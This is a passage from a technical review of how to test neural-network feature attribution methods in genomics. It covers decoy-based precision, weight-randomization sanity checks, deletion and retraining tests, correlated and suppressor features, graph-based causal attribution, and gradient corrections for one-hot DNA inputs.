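Recall does not penalize a method for ranking useless features highly, so Reynolds and Pan also measured precision. They made the decoys by shuffling real genotypes among people, which keeps each variant's frequency but breaks its link with height. They then ranked real variants and decoys together and computed

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top K) / (real variants in the top K).

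This assumes that the top K contains as many useless real variants as decoys. A random ranking would score about 0, and a list without decoys would score 1.

Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.77 in the top 1%, a list of 11,703 features because the decoys doubled the number of inputs. That precision implies about 0.23 decoys per real variant, so the list held about 2,200 decoys and 9,500 real variants. Assuming it held as many useless real variants as decoys, about 7,300 variants were associated with height, which is 77% of the real variants but only 62% of the full list.

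Saliency's precision of 0.92 corresponds to about 900 decoys. Smoothing raised the precision of Integrated Gradients to 0.85 and left saliency's almost unchanged. Precision fell quickly further down the list, to 0.36 for saliency and 0.24 for unsmoothed Integrated Gradients in the top 20%.

These figures describe a network trained with twice the usual number of inputs. A network without decoys could have a somewhat different ranking.

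### Why smoothing rescued the dominant variants

Integrated Gradients missed 61% of the dominant spike-ins, probably because of its baseline. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each variant as the baseline, and only 10% to 14% of people carried a dominant spike-in, so most of the scores they averaged were zero.

Saliency, which uses no baseline, found 99% of the same spike-ins in the same network without smoothing. Smoothing barely changed saliency's results, so noisy gradients are unlikely to have been the main problem. For Integrated Gradients, however, smoothing also moves people's genotypes away from the baseline by adding noise to them.

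Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the input can substantially change the pooled scores, even in a linear network. Suppose two variants have the same weight w. For the first, 12% of people carry one copy and the rest carry none. The second has an allele frequency of 30%, so people carry 0.6 copies on average. With zero copies as the baseline, the pooled scores are 0.12|w| and 0.60|w|. If the attributions are averaged over five noisy copies of each person, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the noise does not cancel completely. A person at the baseline then gets an average absolute score of about 0.36|w| instead of zero. The pooled scores become 0.43|w| and 0.78|w|, and the common variant's advantage shrinks from fivefold to 1.8-fold.

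In this example, smoothing helps only because some noise is left over. With thousands of noisy copies, the scores would return to 0.12|w| and 0.60|w|. If smoothing works the same way in the height network, recall for dominant variants should fall again as the number of copies increases.

Dominance itself probably matters little here. Under random mating, about 97% of people who carry a variant this rare have only one copy, so a dominant variant produces nearly the same data as an additive one.

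But the zeros cannot be the whole explanation. Unsmoothed Integrated Gradients found every additive spike-in, even though their allowed frequencies, 5% to 20%, included some as low as those of the dominant spike-ins. The GWAS also found all the additive spike-ins but only 83% of the dominant ones, which suggests the dominant ones carried weaker signals. Weak signals and many zeros together could have pushed them out of the top 1%.

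A direct test would be to rank variants by the averaged gradient alone, dropping the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ from Integrated Gradients and adding no noise. If recall for dominant variants rose to about 99%, the baseline would be responsible for the lower recall. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, recommend comparing explanations with and without this factor in general.

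### What shuffled decoys miss and knockoffs would add

Nearby variants on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so their genotypes are correlated. Reynolds and Pan shuffled whole blocks of variants, which preserves the correlations among decoys in a block but removes any correlation between a decoy and the real variants.

Suppose one genetic variant affects height and 20 nearby variants are usually inherited with it. The network may rely partly on each of the 21, so all of them rank highly. Their decoys carry no information about height and rank low. The estimated precision is then 1, even though only one of the 21 affects height. This is acceptable if the aim is to find variants associated with height, which Reynolds and Pan's definition of precision counts as correct, but it would mislead a laboratory looking for the causal variant.

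A knockoff is a stricter decoy. It has the same correlations with the other real features as the original does, but adds no information about the outcome once the real features are known. The knockoff of a neighboring variant is therefore also correlated with the causal variant, and can receive undeserved credit just as the neighbor can.

The researcher trains a model on real features and knockoffs together and calculates, for each feature,

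Wᵢ = (score of feature i) − (score of its knockoff).

For a feature that adds no information of its own, Wᵢ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The standard procedure selects features with Wᵢ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with Wᵢ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wᵢ ≥ t) ≤ q,

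where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. If 100 variants have values of at least t and nine have values of −t or below, the ratio is 10%.

Reynolds and Pan suggest knockoffs as an alternative to their decoys, including a version for neural networks called DeepPINK, but note that knockoffs require more computation at this scale. The knockoff guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the genotypes are correlated. When two variants almost always occur together, each knockoff has to be nearly identical to its original. The original and its knockoff then get almost equal scores, and the procedure may select neither variant.

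### Randomizing the weights

Some attribution methods produce plausible results that hardly depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. One is to replace the learned weights with random values, usually layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other is to train a network on shuffled labels until it memorizes them. The attributions should change substantially in both cases.

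Plain gradients passed the test with randomized weights. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same image maps after the weights were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar maps. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking by absolute attribution stayed similar, but the correlation between signed attributions fell to about zero.

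*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) responded to an earlier version of this work. In the images of handwritten digits, about 80% of pixels are black, like the baseline, so Integrated Gradients assigns them zero attribution in any network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two random positive vectors have a correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. Using only the nonblack pixels, Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation of about 0.4 between the trained and randomized networks. This correlation also came from the image, because multiplying the same image by two random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.42. The same distortion can affect one person's genotype attributions if that person matches the baseline at many variants.

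Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirmed that the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ matters. When they removed it from Integrated Gradients in an image network, the similarity between maps before and after randomization fell by almost half.

Other objections concern the test itself. If a digit is the only object in an image, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so correct explanations of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, and highlighted the correct photograph for the trained one.

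Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise gets an excellent score on the randomization test, because two unrelated random maps have almost no similarity. They also pointed out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. A feature that the lower layers do not respond to stays irrelevant, so a faithful map should keep part of its structure. In another test, they covered parts of the image and measured the change in output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than Integrated Gradients on this test, whereas the randomization test had favored the gradient methods over Guided Backpropagation.

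In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes for the randomization test. The first averages attributions over noisy inputs before comparing them. The second randomizes the whole network and checks whether the attributions become more complex, so it doesn't need to measure similarity. Under the second, no attribution method was consistently best across the datasets and networks.

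The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a method passes a randomization test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map appeared to clearly fail by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps before and after randomization, but the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the last three layers of an image network received random weights, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56. For a gene list, the relevant measure is the overlap of the top genes.

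*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) describes an attribution as the combined weight of many paths from the output back to the input. Different sets of paths can produce similar maps, so the study compares the distributions of paths directly, using a distance that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. As the study randomized the layers' weights, this distance rose immediately, then leveled off near its value for a fully random network. Some maps nevertheless kept much of their structure. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, the map from a form of layer-wise relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original.

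The calculation had therefore changed much more than the map. This does not make the map more reliable for users, who see only the map, and the study concludes that such maps remain inadequate for debugging a model. The experiment also left some trained weights in place, including those that produce the queries, keys and values for the transformer's attention layers, and these may account for part of the surviving structure.

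The randomization test takes little computation for a survival network. A researcher can rank the genes in five networks with random weights and compare those lists with the trained network's list. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) runs the same kind of test on a weather model and also compares both sets of attributions with the raw input. If the trained and random networks share 40 of their top 100 genes, instead of the five expected by chance, much of the ranking comes from the data or the architecture rather than from what the network learned. A low overlap is less informative, because a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be useless for the task (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

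### Removing the top features

The deletion tests used to compare path methods on images also work for genes. In a network that predicts survival, a researcher could set the 100 top-ranked genes to their average values and compare the fall in the C-index with the fall after doing the same to 100 random genes.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that the output may also change because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the network. For example, if the top genes include half of a group that normally rises and falls together, the test produces patient profiles in which half the group is average and the other half very active.

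*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to solve this by retraining. Its remove-and-retrain procedure removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. It repeats the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. On artificial data with a deliberately bad ranking, accuracy held steady until the procedure had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

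However, a retrained network can use other features that carry the same information as the removed ones, so accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. In the 2021 study, a network retrained on small photographs kept its original accuracy until the procedure had removed 70% of the pixels, in the order given by Integrated Gradients. The study presents this as evidence that the top-ranked pixels were unimportant, but the original network could have relied on them even if neighboring pixels held enough information to train a new one.

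*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that the procedure also tends to favor blurry maps. In the 2021 study, smoothing one method's maps had improved its score, an early sign of this bias. Removing the pixels that a blurry map ranks highest deletes whole patches of an image, which leaves fewer neighboring pixels from which to infer the missing ones. Gene lists have no spatial neighbors, but a similar bias could favor lists that contain entire groups of correlated genes.

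*GANMEX* (2020) notes that deletion tests one particular model, while remove-and-retrain tests a series of new models and so reveals more about the dataset. Deletion is therefore the more relevant test of faithfulness, even though it creates unnatural inputs. Retraining shows whether the remaining features can replace the removed ones.

Reynolds and Pan ruled out retraining for half a million variants because it would take too much computation. Retraining the survival networks would take a manageable 300 runs per cancer, covering six attribution methods, ten amounts of removal and five repeats. Removing 100 of the 2,000 genes might barely change the C-index, because so many genes track cell proliferation. A more informative test would be to train on the top 100 genes alone and compare the result with networks trained on 100 random genes.

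### Agreement with gene databases

Checking a ranking against databases of known disease genes is much easier than planting features. The survival benchmark by Zuo and colleagues used this check as one of its three measures, and Reynolds and Pan left a similar comparison for future work. The evidence from this check is partly circular, because the databases list genes that earlier studies linked to a disease, and some of those studies used the same public patient collections that researchers now use to train networks. A network may learn an association from the same data that first put the gene in the database, along with any error in those data.

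Databases also favor genes that many people have studied. A gene that is highly active in tumors is easy to measure and attracts more research. It may also get a large attribution because its activity is far from the baseline. The attribution ranking could then agree with the database even if the network hardly used the gene. The bias also means that a method gets no credit for finding a new disease gene.

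Like the literature search on the liver genes, a database check needs a comparison with random gene lists. If 400 of the 2,000 genes are in a database, a random list of 100 will contain about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 25 matches among the top 100 genes would be unremarkable. The random lists should resemble the top genes in expression level and in how many publications mention them.

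A method chosen this way can do worse than others on a different test. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned an image attribution method so that its maps matched outlines people had drawn around objects. On ViT-B/16, it scored 0.711 for agreement with those outlines, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods. But it scored 7.48 on a deletion test, where lower is better, compared with 6.43 for the best method. Tuning a gene ranking to match a database could have the same effect.

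A fairer test would fix the ranking first, then count only matches with genes added to the database later, based on experiments or patients unrelated to the training data. This takes years for a new ranking, but an older one can be tested immediately against the entries added since its publication.

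## Ranking features that are correlated with each other

Suppose two genes have identical expression in every patient, and the correct risk score equals their shared value. At least three linear models then predict every patient's risk perfectly. For a patient whose shared value is 2, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranks the genes differently in each model:

| Weights | Predicted risk | Attributions | Ranking |
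|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 | Gene 1 first |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 and 2 | Gene 2 first |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 and 1 | Tie |

Each ranking is faithful to its model. Setting gene 1 to zero lowers the prediction by 2 in the first model, by 0 in the second and by 1 in the third. Data from more patients of the same kind can't show which model is right, because the models' predictions differ only when the two genes have different values. The ranking therefore depends on which of the three models training happens to produce.

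### The impossibility theorem

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turned this problem into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. It concerns rankings by a global score, such as the mean absolute attribution, and defines three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
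- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Whether a ranking is complete is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, which means that the attributions add up to the change in output. In the third model above, the attributions add up correctly but leave the two genes tied. "Stable" is stricter than usual here because it allows no change between models.

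By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j higher and another scores k higher. This is because a complete ranking must rank one of the two above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it ranks j above k even for the model that scores k higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that two such models exist. They do if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping a model's two inputs then produces another model with the same expected error and the two scores exchanged, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1).

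Correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In the paper's breast cancer data, two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.82 swapped ranks only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs had a stable order. The theorem therefore applies to features that are both strongly correlated and similarly important.

### Neural networks and the two families of methods

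The paper also reports results for 20 neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, which has 569 samples and 30 features. It ranks the features by SHAP values and counts a pair as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 37% for the tree-based models described earlier. Random sampling in the SHAP calculation explains little of this. When only the calculation was repeated, on a single network, 47 pairs were unstable, and using more background samples reduced that to 18.

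Collinearity can't explain all of the instability either. By the paper's count, both features belong to the same correlated group in about 301 of the 435 pairs, so at least 79 of the unstable pairs combine features from different groups. Ordinary variation between training runs and the use of a different train–test split for each seed probably contributed.

The theorem leaves two families of methods. Methods that explain a single model can be faithful and rank every pair of features, but retraining the model may reverse the order. Methods that average over many models can be stable, but they must report interchangeable features as tied. A fixed arbitrary order, such as alphabetical order, is also stable and ranks every pair, but for an interchangeable pair it is wrong for half the models, and the paper treats it as worse than a tie.

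This classification covers only methods that return a definite ranking. A researcher can also report that gene 1 ranked above gene 2 in 60% of the networks, which may be more useful to a laboratory than a tie or a forced order.

### Averaging over many models

The paper recommends averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over at least 25 independently trained models. Let Δ be the true difference between two features' mean scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. An average over M models puts the two features in the wrong order with a probability of about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires

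M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.98, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula gives about 120. In the experiment, this pair's flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and 0% for averages of 50. The 0% is probably too low, because the formula predicts about 14%. The experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 would use the same ones.

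Recomputing the explanation of a single model does not make the ranking more stable. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of the features still flipped about 19% of the time after bootstrapping the SHAP values, while averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7%. Such a low rate suggests that the features were not truly interchangeable, since the averages for interchangeable features would come out in either order half the time. In any one training set, one of two equivalent genes will usually correlate slightly better with the outcome by chance. Averaging over models trained on that same data with different seeds will then usually rank that gene higher, although the other might rank higher in another group of patients.

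Averaging absolute values can also exaggerate the importance of correlated genes. In the opening example, models with weights (3, −2) and (−2, 3) predict just as well as one with weights (1, 0). Averaging the absolute weights of the first two models gives 2.5 for each gene, while averaging their signed weights gives 0.5. This is why the testing protocol described earlier averages the signed attributions first.

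This method requires 25 or more training runs, and the resulting ranking does not describe any one of the trained networks. Hospital staff who use a single network still need that network's own attributions to investigate its errors.

### Deciding when two features are tied

Averages are almost never exactly equal, so users need a rule for declaring ties. The paper divides the mean difference between two features by its standard error and calls the pair unstable if the result, Z, is below 1.96. This rule can give inconsistent results. Suppose genes A, B and C score 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, and each difference has a standard error of 0.0075. Then Z is 1.33 for A and B and for B and C, but 2.67 for A and C, so B ties with both A and C even though A ranks above C.

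Training more models also shrinks the standard error, so ties can disappear even when the difference is too small to matter. Deciding in advance how large a difference would matter avoids this. With 2,000 genes, there are about two million pairs to test, and if every gene were equally important, roughly 100,000 pairs would still differ by more than 1.96 standard errors by chance.

### Scoring groups instead of single features

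Adding up the attributions in a correlated group can remove the instability. In the opening example, the two genes' attributions sum to 2 in all three models. Summing also corrects for dilution. If ten genes share a signal worth 1 and each receives 0.1, an independent gene with a score of 0.2 outranks all of them, even though the group together contributes five times as much as that gene.

The researcher should add the signed attributions within each patient before taking the absolute value of the total, then average over patients. With weights of (3, −2), the attributions for the example patient are 6 and −4. Their sum is 2, as before, but the sum of their absolute values is 10. Raw gradients are less suitable for summing. If gene 2 always equals minus gene 1, models with weights of (1, 0) and (0, −1) make the same predictions, but their gradients sum to 1 and −1 respectively.

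Owen values, a variant of Shapley values, divide the prediction among groups of features first and then among the members of each group. *Causal Integrated Gradients* compared several attribution methods on simulated gene expression data by how well they recovered the genes that drove the simulation. An explainer based on Owen values, which grouped features by their correlations, did best among the methods that did not use the known regulatory network.

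Group scores do not show which feature in the group matters. For linked genetic variants, a group score identifies a region of the chromosome, and finding the causal variant takes further evidence. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests telling readers they may choose any feature from a group. That advice is reasonable for building a predictor, but not for choosing which variant to study in a laboratory, because perhaps only one of the linked variants affects the trait.

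The boundaries of a group can be arbitrary. If feature B has a correlation of 0.8 with both A and C, but A and C have a correlation of only 0.4 with each other, a cutoff of 0.5 links A to C only through B, so whether they share a group depends on the grouping rule. Researchers should set this rule before they see the scores and check whether a slightly different cutoff changes the top groups.

### Removing redundant features before training

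Another option is to keep only one gene from each correlated group and train on the reduced set. This can make the ranking more stable, but the choice of which gene to keep is still arbitrary. Because it is made before training, the discarded genes cannot appear in the ranking, even if one of them is the cause.

Changing the training penalty avoids discarding genes. In their simulated leukemia study, Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a linear model that penalizes squared weights as well as absolute ones, and it spread credit among correlated genes by itself. In the opening example, the absolute weights sum to 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), but the squared weights sum to 1 for the first two and only 0.5 for the third, so the squared penalty favors equal weights. Weight decay in a neural network also penalizes squared weights, so it may have a similar effect. But genes with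 equal weights do not necessarily have equal effects in the disease.

Removing a correlated feature can also destroy information. Suppose

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is the signal the model should predict and d is unrelated noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the two features have a correlation of 0.95, and many filters would remove one. Yet x₁ alone explains only 10% of the variance in s and x₂ alone explains none, while x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly.

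### Suppressor variables

The best model in this example has weights of 1 and −1, so saliency ranks the two features equally, although x₂ alone contains no information about the target. For a patient with a signal of 2 and noise of 3, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline assigns 5 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. A feature like x₂, which the model uses to remove noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

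*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to detect unusual readings. Age can then receive a large attribution even though the disease is equally common at all ages.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general case, in which both features contain noise and the two noises have correlation c. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative feature and s₂ in the suppressor, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times that of the informative feature. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01, so saliency ranks the suppressor first.

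Haufe and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Tests that delete or shuffle features do not reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse.

The problem also occurs in nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used two independent signals and one source of noise:

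x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the signals, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The derivatives of this product are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for the suppressor x₃. With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, they are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor ranks first. This happens whenever the two signals have opposite signs, which is the case in about half the samples. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, the gradient, LIME and a version of SHAP all gave the suppressor substantial importance.

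One remedy is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the linear example, the output is s, which has zero covariance with x₂. Gjølbye and colleagues' PatternLocal method extends this to nonlinear models. It approximates the model near one sample with a linear function, then measures how each feature varies with that function's output across nearby training samples. In the simulation, it reduced the suppressor's score almost to zero.

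PatternLocal needs enough training samples near the sample it explains, which is a serious limitation with 2,000 genes and a few hundred patients. For images, the method can first combine pixels into larger regions. The equivalent for gene expression would be to combine genes into groups.

Covariance scores also change what the ranking means. In the opening example, all three models have the same output for every patient, so both genes receive the same covariance score in each model. The ranking is stable, but it gives credit to a gene even when the model assigns that gene a weight of zero. In a survival network that relied on one proliferation gene, hundreds of other genes that correlate with proliferation could receive similar scores.

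### Whether the model uses a suppressor

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature statistically unrelated to the target should not count as important. Haufe and colleagues require the same of attribution methods, because people use attributions to discover new associations and to choose what to intervene on.

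The model does use x₂, however. Raising x₂ by 1 while keeping x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1, and if a laboratory stopped measuring x₂, the predictions would get much worse. In Chen and colleagues' terms, an attribution true to the model should credit x₂, while one true to the data should not. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction when choosing between versions of Shapley values.

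Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" a feature like x₂, since its output is statistically independent of x₂. If the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the prediction stays the same. The two sides are describing different changes: one changes x₂ alone, and the other changes the noise that affects both features. A researcher debugging the network needs to know about x₂, but a researcher looking for biomarkers would waste an experiment on it.

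However, requiring every important feature to be associated with the target on its own would be too strict. In the nonlinear example, x₁ and x₂ are also individually unrelated to the label, although together with x₃ they determine it. The same requirement could exclude pairs of genetic variants that matter only in combination, like those Reynolds and Pan planted in their height data. Reporting each top gene's own association with the outcome is still useful, but a gene without one could be either a suppressor or part of an interaction.

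### Attributing along a graph of gene regulation

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (October 2026) divides credit among correlated genes using a graph, supplied by the user, in which arrows run from each regulator to the genes it controls. A separate model learns to predict each gene from its regulators. As the inputs move from the baseline to the actual sample, the method splits each gene's change into a part explained by its regulators and a remainder. It credits the explained part to the regulators and the remainder to the gene itself.

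For example, suppose a network's output equals x₂, and each unit of x₁ raises x₂ by one unit. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal version gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. These attributions also satisfy completeness, but x₁ ranks first even though the network doesn't use it. The paper therefore describes the method as true to the data and not meant for debugging a model.

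In the opening example, if the graph has an arrow from gene 1 to gene 2, gene 1 receives the entire attribution in all three models. The ranking is then the same across models and has no tie, but it is no longer faithful to the model with weights of (0, 1). If the arrow pointed the other way, gene 2 would receive the entire attribution instead, so the ranking is stable because the graph determines it, whether or not the graph is correct.

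The main test on real data used 24,562 blood cells and 6,941 genes. A network learned to classify cells by whether they had received interferon-β, an immune signaling protein. The regulatory graph came from OmniPath, a database of known interactions, and connected 3,792 of the genes. For the other genes, the method is the same as ordinary Integrated Gradients. The paper checked how highly each method ranked transcription factors (genes whose proteins control other genes) that respond to interferon-β. No definitive list of these transcription factors exists, so the paper identified them with SCENIC, a tool that infers regulation partly from the expression data.

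Causal Integrated Gradients ranked these transcription factors higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP did, with enrichment scores two to three times as large. But the test compared them with all other genes, so a method that favored every transcription factor could also do well. Comparing responsive transcription factors with unresponsive ones would be a harder test.

The method did worse at finding genes whose expression changed after treatment. Across seven cell types, such genes made up 34% to 52% of its top ten, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods. The paper suggests this is because regulators often control a response without much change in their own expression. A researcher looking for a simple marker of interferon-β exposure would therefore do better with ordinary Integrated Gradients.

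The variation in rank across five training seeds, described earlier, also depended on a gene's position in the SCENIC network. The table shows the median standard deviation of percentile rank, which would be 0.278 if the rankings were unrelated.

| Position in the network | Causal Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top regulators | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.194 |
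| One step below | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Two steps below | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.124 |
| Three steps below | 0.104 | 0.097 | 0.130 |

The causal method was the most stable for the top regulators, but ordinary Integrated Gradients was slightly more stable everywhere else.

To test how much the graph matters, the paper damaged the correct graph in its simulated data. It measured how well the method recovered the driving transcription factors, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. With the correct graph, the score was 97.8. Changing the links among the driving genes had these effects:

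| Change | 25% of links | 50% of links | 75% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False links do little harm, probably because the model that predicts genes from their regulators learns to ignore them. Reversed links are much worse because they pass credit from regulators to the genes those regulators control. A database that includes many uncertain interactions may be safer than one that omits real ones, provided the directions are right.

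Real gene regulation also contains feedback loops, which the method can't represent. To remove them from the interferon-β graph, the paper deleted 399 of 12,136 links. A regulator missing from the data is a harder problem, because its effect stays in the unexplained part of a gene's change, and the method attributes the effect to that gene instead.

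## How attribution fails in DNA, single-cell, image and language models

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a feature. An expression level can rise by 1%, but a letter of DNA or a word can only be replaced by another. Networks first convert letters and words into numbers, and the gradient is computed as if those numbers could vary freely. The resulting errors and their remedies depend on the kind of input.

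### DNA sequences

A network that takes DNA as input usually receives four numbers per position, one for each letter. In this one-hot encoding, A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The four numbers always sum to 1, so every real sequence, including those in the training data, lies on a flat surface called the simplex. The network can therefore behave in any way off it without losing accuracy.

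Two networks can make the same prediction for every possible DNA sequence and still have different saliency maps. Adding the term 5(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) for one position to a trained network's output changes no prediction, because the term is zero for every real sequence, but it raises all four partial derivatives at that position by 5.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient that points off the simplex. The unit vector perpendicular to the surface is n = (½, ½, ½, ½). If G is the gradient at one position and μ is the mean of its four entries, then G · n = 2μ, and the perpendicular part is

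(G · n) n = (μ, μ, μ, μ).

The correction is therefore to subtract the mean gradient at each position. Suppose a sequence has the letter A at two positions:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, gradient | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Position 1, corrected | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Position 2, gradient | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Position 2, corrected | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

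The correction lowers the score of the A at position 1 from 1.1 to 0.2, moving it from first to second, while the other score stays at 0.6. The A's original gradient pointed mostly off the simplex, at 78° to the surface.

The correction doesn't change the differences between letters. Changing A to T at position 1 lowers the output by an estimated 0.5 with or without it. The correction therefore matters for maps that score only the letter present, but not for estimates of a mutation's effect.

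An all-zero baseline for Integrated Gradients also lies off the simplex, as does every point on the path before the actual sequence. A baseline of 0.25 for every letter keeps the path on the simplex. The differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ then sum to zero at each position, so the gradient's off-simplex part cancels when the user adds the four letters' attributions. If the gradient at position 1 is constant along the path, the total is 0.75 × 1.1 − 0.25 × (0.9 + 1.0 + 0.6) = 0.2, which is the corrected score.

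In networks trained on artificial sequences, Majdandzic and colleagues found that the gradient was more than 30° off the simplex at 20% to 40% of positions, more than 45° off at 10% to 20%, and more than 60° off at 5% to 15%. Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar results. A vector pointing in a random direction in four dimensions would exceed those angles 39%, 18% and 6% of the time, so the alignment is weak at best, although the paper describes the learned functions as largely aligned with the simplex. Larger random weights at the start of training produced larger off-simplex gradients, presumably because nothing in the data corrects them.

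The main test used 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters containing known motifs, the short patterns that proteins recognize. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true motifs for saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients. It takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse, so Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying it. But the visible effect can be small because many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores.

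In silico mutagenesis avoids the problem by never leaving the simplex. *Global importance analysis* describes it as changing one letter at a time, running the network on each altered sequence and subtracting the original prediction. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* calls this the gold standard for computing the effects of mutations, but a sequence of L letters takes 3L extra runs. A 200-letter sequence needs 600 runs and a 500,000-letter sequence needs 1.5 million, whereas the gradient takes one backward pass.

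Single mutations can also miss redundant features. If a sequence has two copies of a binding site and either one is enough, no single mutation changes the prediction, and both sites score zero. Mutating two letters at a time could reveal them, but testing every pair in a 200-letter sequence would take about 179,000 model runs.

No attribution method makes up for a network that generalizes badly. In their review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) point out that a network can predict unseen stretches of the genome well and still have learned a function so rough that its gradients are unstable. Most such networks have learned from a single reference genome, and their predictions for altered sequences, which in silico mutagenesis relies on, are less dependable. A misleading attribution map may therefore correctly describe a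 network that has learned the wrong rules. The review recommends combining several interpretation methods and training on experiments that deliberately edit DNA.

When a network predicts a whole profile of activity along the DNA, the user has to reduce the profile to one number before computing a gradient. Nagai and colleagues also warn that the choice of reduction can strongly affect the attribution map.

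### Single-cell models

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene expression in individual cells. A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large number of cells, and researchers then adapt it to tasks such as identifying cell types.

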